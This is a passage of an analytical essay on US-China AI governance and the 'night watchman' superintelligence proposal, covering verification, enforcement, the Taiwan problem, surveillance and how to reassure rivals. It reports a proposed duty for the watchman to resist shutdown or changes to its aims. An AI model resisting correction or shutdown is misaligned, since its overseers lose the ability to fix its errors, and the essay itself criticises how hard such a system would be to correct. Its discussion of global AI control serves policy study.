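| What they can do about it | Attack the project | Destroy the other side's computing power and lose their own |
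| What is allowed in the meantime | Whatever rivals will tolerate | Development up to a shared ceiling |
| Main weakness | States may misjudge a project and attack too early or too late | Both governments have to sign, and stay |

Mutual destruction should work well against an open violation. If China expelled the American auditors and started a huge training run in a declared data centre, both sides would know where the chips were, and China would have a lot to lose.

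It works much less well against a hidden project. Suppose American officials learned that China was training a forbidden model on its missing 1.5%, but not where. If they destroyed China's declared data centres and lost their own, the hidden chips would be among the few still working. Retaliating would then make the breakout more likely to succeed, so the officials might do nothing.

Plan A deals with this mainly by making hidden chips unimportant. The legal projects keep growing, so a secret one falls further behind. Stricter limits on what is legal would make a hidden data centre more valuable. This is a good argument for allowing AI development to continue during an agreement, and the one that people who want a complete halt will find hardest to accept.

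### Who keeps the lead?

All these schemes address what each side can see, but Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that seeing everything would not settle the real dispute, which is about power. Two countries can agree that uncontrolled AI is dangerous and still disagree about who stays ahead, who sets the limits on AI and who inspects military sites. Washington would find Plan A hard to accept because it gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. If the deal protected the American lead instead, Beijing would see it as a way of holding China down.

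Some American analysts argue along these lines. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, writes that China gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. The institute also argues that counting and capping AI the way arms controllers count and cap missiles makes no sense, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the contest is over industrial inputs such as chips, factories and talent. This second point is weaker than the first, since a system for tracking chips would count one of those inputs directly.

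In the scenario, neither country keeps the lead. The United States and China raise the ceiling together, and people everywhere can use the resulting AIs. The AI Futures Project thinks China would accept because it shares the fear of losing control and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The scenario doesn't explain why Washington would sign, and instead assumes that American leaders make wise decisions. They might prefer a tie to an uncontrolled race even while ahead, but they would have to believe that the race was very dangerous or that their lead wouldn't last.

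Gan's model suggests that the dispute over the lead would also affect how long a deal could hold. In the basic example, each country expects half of the control over the future if they race. If the leader expects 55%, the follower gains less from the agreement and has more reason to cheat, so cooperation can last only until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. If the leader expects 60%, it can last only until month 2.9.

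Making the two countries more equal in capability creates a different problem, because a pause may never start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would need only 4.4 months to catch up. At Gan's basic cost of monitoring, no pause between them could start, though one could at half that cost. Between exactly level countries, cooperation would last 12.4 months if a 12-month lead were decisive, but would never begin if a six-month lead were enough.

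So giving China time to catch up, the concession most likely to win its signature, would also shorten the warning that each side gets. Under Gan's assumptions, Plan A's pause could last the intended five years only with much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or a stronger response than restarting the race. Plan A's threat of destruction might be such a response, at least to open violations.

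Plan A also contains hardly any procedures for making decisions, according to the critical post. If American and Chinese experts disagreed about whether a new model was safe enough to raise the ceiling, a perfect view of each other's data centres would not settle whose judgement should prevail.

### Losing the ability to act

Governments may also wait until there is nothing effective left to do. Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 developments that could make it harder to restrain AI later, and judges how easily governments could undo each one. A selection:

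| Development | Can governments undo it? |
|---|---|
| States refuse international inspection | Yes |
| States are unwilling to punish violations | Yes |
| AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
| Too many chips spread beyond tracking | With difficulty |
| Training works well across scattered small clusters | With difficulty |
| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty |
| Algorithms become far more efficient | Almost impossible |
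| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

Governments can mostly undo political failures but not technical ones. A crisis might change a government's mind about inspections within weeks, as the 11 September attacks changed minds about cooperating against terrorism, but it would not make people forget an efficient algorithm.

Baker and colleagues accept that compute limits can't work for ever. Chips get better and more numerous, and algorithms need fewer of them, so a small data centre will eventually be able to produce an ability that takes a huge one today. They see verification as a way to watch the frontier, so that governments understand each new ability and can prepare defences before it spreads. On this view, a monitor gives people time to prepare, and its value depends on how they use that time.

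Barnett's most troubling example is deleting a model that both countries have agreed is too dangerous to keep. During normal training, a company saves many copies of the model and spreads them over thousands of chips. Even if every copy were deleted, no known method could prove this to a rival. The two sides would therefore have to monitor every machine able to run the model, which is far harder than preventing a large training run.

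Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably also be worried enough to punish a violation abroad. This may be too optimistic, because a government can restrain its own companies by passing a law, while punishing a nuclear-armed rival may mean risking war. Gan's empty threat shows that being very worried can also be a reason to hold back.

He is more convincing on timing. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before its developers train it, so there may be no clear warning that the last chance has come. He therefore recommends steps that cost little now and keep the option open: locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, funding research on monitoring devices and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities. Governments could take these steps without agreeing to stop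 anything.

Even these steps would come too late for some purposes if a company had already trained a model that could do AI research by itself. Such a model could make algorithms more efficient while running on relatively few chips. If the United States and China then agreed to give up the model, each would have to assume that the other had kept a copy.

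## What if the monitor itself had the power to keep the peace?

A government that detects a violation may be afraid to respond, or may have no way to stop it. A monitor with its own forces would not have to rely on governments to enforce the rules. The 2025 forum post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligence of this kind, called the night watchman.

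The post's author works on AI alignment and wrote it after a week at Forethought, a research organisation that did not endorse it. In its scenario, the United States and China are racing, and within a year or two AI will go from giving people modest help with important decisions to being superintelligent. Researchers in this scenario have also learned how to build AI they can trust, though its owners could still use it to attack.

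### What it would do

The night watchman would leave murder and theft to national police. Its main duties would be to:

- stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism
- prevent anyone from training a rival superintelligence, or audit the rival to make sure it will not interfere
- resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure that its founders set in advance
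- prevent lock-in, such as a dictatorship that AI makes permanent.

The fourth duty also covers early claims to space. In the post's hypothetical example, England gave up its parts of Canada in 1700 in exchange for the rest of the galaxy. Nobody today should feel bound by such a treaty, because the signatories didn't understand what they were giving away and couldn't speak for later generations.

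These duties would involve the AI in countries' internal affairs more than the name "night watchman" suggests, because genocides and dictatorships mostly happen within one state's borders. An authoritarian government that signed up would be accepting an AI whose duties include stopping governments like it from becoming permanent. The post predicts that all the major powers will agree to some version of the night watchman, but it doesn't explain why an authoritarian government would accept that duty.

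### The AI nanny

After writing the post, its author learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022, under almost the same name. Dalrymple, lead author on the gatekeeper paper, has since turned towards coalitions of aligned AIs, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI nanny" more than a decade earlier. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI that would control worldwide surveillance systems and a huge number of robots. It would protect people from dangerous technology while they worked out how to create a superintelligence safely.

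| | AI nanny | Night watchman |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | As far above humans as humans are above apes | Above every other AI |
| Improving itself | Only slowly | One of its duties |
| Other tasks | Help to end disease, scarcity and involuntary death | Few |
| How it ends | Hands control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | The major powers agree to retire it |

According to *Nanny AI*, an online reference entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. Goertzel disagrees with a similar complaint because he thinks the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it redesigns itself, and his nanny would avoid this by staying much the same.

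The night watchman can't avoid this, because it has to keep improving. But if the nanny stays the same for 200 years, it has to hold back every technology that could threaten it for just as long. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a later paper by Goertzel, even considers a nanny that would hold back superintelligence for ever.

Goertzel openly acknowledges the risk of a mistake. He answers only "Oops" to an imagined critic who asks what would happen if someone discovered a fatal flaw soon after people had switched the nanny on and could no longer undo it.

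### It has to stay ahead of everyone

Despite its narrow remit, the night watchman has to remain more capable than any AI it may need to stop.

Suppose the night watchman starts out ten times as capable as its nearest rival, on some suitable measure. If the rival's capability doubled every six months and the night watchman's every seven, the rival would catch up in less than 12 years. The night watchman could prevent this by stopping the rival from improving faster than it does. But it would then also control how fast medicine and industry could advance wherever they depended on AI, which is not one of its listed duties.

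Staying ahead would also take chips and electricity. The post suggests that the night watchman could earn what it needs by taking part in the world economy. It might then become one of the world's largest companies as well as its strongest military power.

Each improvement also risks changing the night watchman's aims. If each new version had a 99% chance of keeping the original aims, the chance that all 50 versions would keep them would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss this as a problem of succession. One solution is to build each AI to refuse to help create a successor without the same restrictions. They warn that this would be very hard and could be dangerous, because it would make mistakes harder to correct. Someone could also use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

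### Writing the rules and changing them

The major powers would first negotiate a document that sets out the night watchman's duties. They would then watch its training closely enough to be confident that the watchman followed the document and had no hidden loyalty. The second step may be harder, because rivals don't yet have a reliable way to prove this about an AI model. The author thinks a process that the powers mostly trust might be realistic.

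The author models the negotiations on the US Constitution. The American states disagreed about the slave trade and how many representatives each should have, but they compromised because almost any union was better for them than none. By the same logic, the major powers should prefer many possible versions of the night watchman to an uncontrolled race.

This is a fair argument that governments could agree, but it also suggests they might agree to something unjust. The Constitution protected the slave trade for twenty years, the people it harmed most had no say, and the states later fought a civil war over slavery. A night watchman might enforce a similar compromise far more effectively than any eighteenth-century government could.

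To settle disputes about the rules, the post suggests a panel that works like a court. Alternatively, the night watchman could predict what a particular panel of people would agree on, or work out a fair bargain between the major powers, weighted by their strength.

Changing the rules, or retiring the night watchman, would require a consensus of the major powers. Suppose there are five, and each independently has an 80% chance of supporting a badly needed change and a 20% chance of supporting a harmful one.

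| Votes needed | Chance that a needed change passes | Chance that a harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |
| Any three | 94% | 6% |

Consensus would protect the night watchman from capture, but it would also make a bad rule very hard to remove. The rules would also need to define a major power. The author doesn't want to name the United States or China, because in a century either country might matter much less. But any general test, such as population or wealth, would give countries a new reason to compete for whatever it measured.

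### What would it do about Taiwan?

China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The post's author would like the night watchman to prevent an invasion, but accepts that an exception might be necessary to get China to sign.

A rule against invading other states doesn't settle the case of Taiwan, because the dispute is partly about whether Taiwan is a state. The founders would have to choose a rule, and any rule they chose would favour someone.

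| Rule | Would it stop a Chinese invasion? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan counts as a state | Yes | Taiwan can declare independence without fear of war |
| Taiwan counts as part of China | No | American help for Taiwan may count as an attack on China |
| Nobody may use force across the strait | Yes | China loses its main threat, though nobody has to call Taiwan a state |
| China may invade, and others may defend Taiwan | No | The night watchman stands aside from a war between major powers |

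The second rule could perversely require the night watchman to protect a Chinese invasion fleet if American ships fired on it.

China might accept the third rule if Taiwan also promised not to declare independence, but someone would then have to enforce that promise. If the night watchman did it, a machine built to prevent violence would be punishing a political declaration.

Less violent actions are also hard to classify. One commenter on the post asks what would happen if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. A blockade or a cyberattack on the power grid raises the same problem. Another commenter worries about a superintelligence that uses propaganda to tear a rival society apart. The night watchman could forbid this only if it had a rule for telling propaganda from legitimate persuasion.

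The methods for resolving disputes still involve political choices. A panel's decision would depend on who chose its members. A bargain in proportion to each side's strength would favour China over Taiwan, whatever the people of Taiwan wanted.

A more intelligent AI might find compromises that diplomats had missed and could predict the effects of each rule better than they can. But the choice between self-government for Taiwan and China's territorial claim is not a question of fact. Even rules that nearly everyone supports can be hard to write down. A supplement to *AI 2040* acknowledges that a superintelligence might have to think seriously to work out exactly where a ban on torture or slavery should begin.

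### Would states give up force?

Some commenters doubt that any major power would give up the option of invading as a last resort. One points out that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, although they could have found some. The same commenter asks why an agreement would need a superintelligence, since states can already threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who breaks a promise. Perhaps states make so few binding promises because they don't know what they want to promise. If that is right, the night watchman would enforce agreements, but states would still have the harder problem of deciding what to agree to.

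The best reply is that governments may change their minds when the danger is closer. Goertzel expects cooperation to become much easier once world leaders understand the risks. A night watchman might also reliably use its forces and surveillance for only one purpose, which human peacekeepers can't do.

Another objection is that a ban on war would change every later negotiation. The terms each side can get depend on its *fallback*, which is what it would get without a deal. At present, a state's fallback includes what it could get by going to war.

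Suppose country B holds a territory worth 100 points that country A wants. If they fought, A would have a 60% chance of winning it, and each side would lose 20 points in the fighting. War is therefore worth 40 points to A and 20 to B. Avoiding war saves them 40 points in total, and if they divide this saving equally, A gets 60 and B gets 40.

Now suppose the night watchman bans war. B can keep the whole territory, and A gets nothing. A would give up 60 points by joining, so it refuses.

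The two countries might still reach a deal. If their negotiations had a 25% chance of failing and leading to war, A could expect 55 points without the night watchman, and B 35. The night watchman would save the 10 points that they would lose to war on average, so both would do at least as well under a treaty that gave A between 55 and 65 points. But they'd have to divide the territory before switching the night watchman on, because A could no longer threaten B afterwards.

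This weakens one of the proposal's main attractions, that it lets people postpone the biggest decisions until they are wiser and safer. On Earth, the founders could protect existing borders and property, though countries unhappy with their borders would object. In space there is hardly any property to protect, so the founders would have to choose a fallback from scratch.

### Surveillance and tyranny

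The night watchman should watch no more than its job requires, but even a narrow job may require a lot of surveillance. Troops gathering on a border are easy to see, whereas a terrorist might make a virus in a small laboratory. An AI whose only task is preventing pandemics may therefore have to watch a great many rooms.

One commenter suggests an AI inspector that would search widely for self-replicating weapons and then erase everything except its report. Harack similarly argues for using software instead of human inspectors. Another commenter replies that a government could start with honest searches for bioweapons and later use the same system for something else.

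Relying on a trustworthy founder is especially risky. *How to make the future better* argues that even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needs people's labour. If such a state also controlled the night watchman, neither its citizens nor other countries could do much to resist it. One commenter thinks any global body with a monopoly on force is alarmingly close to global authoritarianism.

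The author answers that the night watchman would have a limited role, wouldn't decide how to divide up the universe and could be amended or retired. If countries eventually formed a world government, the night watchman wouldn't interfere as long as nobody was coerced. But these are limits on what it is supposed to do, and if it went wrong, nobody would have the power to enforce these limits.

Goertzel considers whether the builders might secretly program the nanny to obey only them. He replies that they would have a good reason not to, since anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. This might deter a few programmers, but a government with an army would have less to fear. His other suggestion, an open and international development process, is more convincing.

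### One design or many?

If the world depended on one night watchman, a flaw in it would affect everyone at once. The most careful discussion of this problem concerns a much more distant future. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) asks how people could govern settlements around other stars, where news of a crime might take millions of years to arrive, far too late for punishment from a distance. It proposes putting a watchman on every spacecraft that leaves the solar system. Each watchman would remain stronger than anyone in the new colony and let no further craft leave without a copy of itself.

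The watchmen would enforce a short code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Beyond that, each colony could govern itself as it liked.

The watchmen could all share one design, or engineers could create several designs to enforce the same code. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, and each covers an equal share of the colonies.

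| | One design | Ten designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one design has a flaw | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all of them have a flaw | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Average share of colonies with a flawed watchman | 1% | 1% |

Whether one watchman design is safer than ten depends on what a flaw would do. Forethought worries that a colony might trigger *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter as it spread at the speed of light. If one unguarded colony could do this, ten designs would be nearly ten times as dangerous as one. But if a flawed watchman oppressed only its own colony, ten designs would be much safer, because they would almost never all fail. In practice the advantage would be smaller, since different designs may share blind spots.

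The same trade-off exists on Earth. A pandemic can start in any country whose watchman misses it, which is a reason to use the best design everywhere. But the risk of tyranny is a reason to vary the design, because people may be able to escape to a country whose watchman works differently.

If a single watchman's failure could cause a catastrophe, every watchman would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole of the future, to be well below one. A billion galaxies with a million settled star systems each would have 10¹⁵ watchmen, one per system. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.01, each could have at most a one in 10¹⁷ chance of ever failing.

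Forethought accepts that its plan is a form of lock-in. The code may block moral progress if it's too broad or too hard to change, but people will find ways around it if it's too short or too easy to change. The essay suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another.

The authors would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the watchmen would enforce only the narrow code. They wouldn't trust any present government with so much surveillance, but they think it will probably become possible to build AI with a provably limited remit.

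This is a sensible condition, and it should apply to a night watchman on Earth too. No current AI model meets it. A watchman on Earth might also have to start work within a couple of years of the first superintelligence, while Forethought would be willing to delay the spacecraft until people had thought carefully about the design and code.

### Weaker versions

The 2025 post also describes several ways to divide or reduce the night watchman's power.

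| Version | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems for biological threats, dangerous AI and negotiation | A flaw in one need not affect the others | The system that polices AI must still be stronger than any other AI |
| A division of powers: one system chooses an action, another checks that it is within the remit, a third carries it out | Harder to abuse | Slower, and no safer if all three share a blind spot |
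| An American and a Chinese night watchman, each overseeing the other side | Neither country has to trust a joint system | They may disagree, with nobody above them |
| Diplomacy without force | Countries give up much less | Cannot stop a determined attacker |

Separate American and Chinese night watchmen would be the easiest version to start, because each country could build its own. But the world would again have two rival superintelligences, each with orders to use force. If China invaded Taiwan, for example, the American watchman might try to stop the invasion while the Chinese watchman tried to stop the American one.

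One commenter suggests giving the night watchmen separate territories instead, so that people could move to the one they preferred. This would offer some protection against tyranny, but less against pandemics or a rival superintelligence, since either could start in the most lenient territory and spread.

A purely diplomatic night watchman could prevent wars that start from a mistake, by giving each side a better estimate of what the other intends. It would do little about a commitment problem, since it could not force anyone to keep a promise. It might also be risky, because an AI that could talk any government out of a war might be able to talk it into other things.

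Another commenter would limit the monitor's duties instead of its power. This "Guardian AI" would stop only rival superintelligences and self-replicating weapons, such as engineered viruses. It wouldn't need a rule about Taiwan, and the major powers might accept it more easily because they would keep their armies. But it would allow ordinary wars, including wars between nuclear powers. It would also still have to be stronger than every other AI, so the risk of tyranny wouldn't be much smaller.

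### Reassuring everyone else

If one country built the night watchman alone, its rivals might attack before the watchman was ready. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use an overwhelming advantage in AI to threaten their survival. They call this strategy *restraint*.

One difficulty is that a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that dominates the world. Another is that intentions change, so a rival may believe the current president and still fear the next one, or fear what power will do to the current one.

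Patell and Guest use a simple game to show why many peaceful gestures would fail. In the game, an aggressive government would gain 100 points from dominating its rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing. If a government gives up 10 points to make a gesture of goodwill, such as an expensive aid programme, the rival still can't tell which kind of government it faces, because an aggressive one would also give up 10 points to avoid an early attack and gain 100 later.

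A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise can work, but it has to be at least 100 points. Damage to a country's reputation probably isn't enough. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries would have little influence over a state that no longer needed them.

Patell and Guest suggest stronger measures, which they admit are speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy the chips, so the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

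The night watchman could also build *active shields*, which Drexler proposed in 1987 as weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. With these weapons, it could defend countries but not conquer them, as long as active shields made up most of its arsenal and nobody could trick them. The weapons would have to identify who had attacked first, and both sides would have reason to deceive them. A missile that switches itself off outside a certain area is simpler, because it only has to track its own location.

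Less drastic measures could start sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and Congress could take back more control over decisions to use force. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be, especially if rivals are unsure what to expect.

A rival would have to believe three things before it had reason to attack: that AI can give a country overwhelming power, that the United States will get that power, and that the United States will use it against the rival. Suppose the rival thinks losing its sovereignty would be five times as bad as fighting a war now. It would then attack if it put the chance of losing its sovereignty above 20%. If it gives each of the three beliefs a 60% chance, the combined chance is 0.6³, or about 22%, which is enough for it to attack.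 If peaceful measures lower the chance it gives the last belief to 50%, the combined chance falls to 18%, which is below the threshold.

These modest measures would not be enough if a country openly built a night watchman by itself, because its rivals' confidence in the first two beliefs would rise close to 100%. They would then stay at peace only if they thought there was less than a 20% chance that the country would turn the night watchman against them.
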